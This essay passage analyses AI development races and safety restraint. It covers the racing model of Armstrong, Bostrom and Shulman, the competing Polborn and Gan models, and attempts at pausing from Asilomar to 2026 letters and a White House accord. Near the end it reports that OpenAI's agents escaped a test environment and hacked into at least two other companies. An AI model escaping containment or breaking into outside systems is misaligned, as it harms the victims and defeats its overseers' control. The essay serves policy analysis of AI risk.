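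The obvious objection is that progress has often come from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is also weaker when an action is irreversible, because other scientists can correct a maverick's bad theory but may not be able to undo the release of a system that nobody can control.

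The same arithmetic applies to reaching an agreement in the first place. If a treaty needs every actor's signature and each has a 95% chance of signing, the treaty has a 77% chance of success with five actors and an 8% chance with 50.

### When more competitors raise the danger

Competition gives actors a reason to proceed even when they know that doing so is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

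Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, and cutting corners mostly decides it when μ is small. All the teams have the same level of enmity, e, towards one another. When e is 0, they don't care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds a risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

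s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers safety because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by taking a risk.

The results change when teams know more. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
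|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean a greater chance of disaster, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When every team can see the others' capability, a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Falling behind may also lead teams to develop AI less safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a simplified race with human participants and reports this effect in its title.

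Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concludes that two competitors are the worst case. A single developer would be safer than two, but adding a third or fourth makes everyone less reckless, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many rivals. With N equal competitors, the gain from taking slightly more risk is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The result holds when competitors value winning much less than they fear catastrophe.

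Gan finds instead that total risk rises with the number of companies in the cases he calculates, even when each company does less capability research. The two models reach different results mainly because they describe different kinds of catastrophe. Polborn's model has one unknown threshold, and only the most reckless developer's choice affects the risk, so ten companies at the same level are no more dangerous than one. In Gan's model, each company's system adds a separate risk.

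Polborn's model fits AI better if companies' systems fail together, which could happen if they all use similar neural networks and the method has a basic flaw. Gan's fits better if accidents are separate, such as one company's badly configured test. Both kinds of failure seem possible, so the claim that more companies always means more danger is too strong.

In Gan's scenario, three racing companies go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a shared limit on compute for capability research, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If only one company adopted the limit, its rivals would slow down, but less than under a shared limit. The percentages come from an illustrative scenario, and the model can't reproduce the assumed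 race if the transition takes less than about 13 months.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common description of such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the danger to the racer too, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company or government that could trust its rivals to hold back would have a selfish reason to hold back too. Verifying that rivals are holding back would then do more good than in a true prisoner's dilemma.

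### Three attempts at restraint

In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work after a pause of less than a year.

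The pause in biology was easier than a pause in AI would be, for several reasons. The people who agreed to stop were largely the people who would have done the experiments. Few companies had money at stake yet, and the scientists were postponing a particular kind of experiment while the rest of biology continued.

In 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, as quoted by Polborn, called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for a government moratorium if they could not arrange a pause quickly. No such pause took place, and OpenAI's data-centre power grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The letter doesn't seem to have changed researchers' opinions much, since the share of those surveyed who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority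 was almost the same in late 2023 as in 2022. It may have had more influence on politicians and the public, which the surveys didn't measure.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, employees of frontier US AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By early August, the letter had 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). If all of them were researchers, they would make up about 9% to 33% of the estimated 4,000 to 15,000 frontier researchers.

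OpenAI supported the idea. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help develop ways to do so. It did not commit to a date or a limit.

OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but probably not because of the letter. On 21 July, a week before the letter, it revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause model training. In August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning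 run on hold until the 28th. One company can evidently pause for a few weeks after its own accident, but getting its rivals to pause before an accident is much harder.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Audits could reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety, but in his model each company still gains just as much from speeding up. Even if every company in his main scenario put 25% of its compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.
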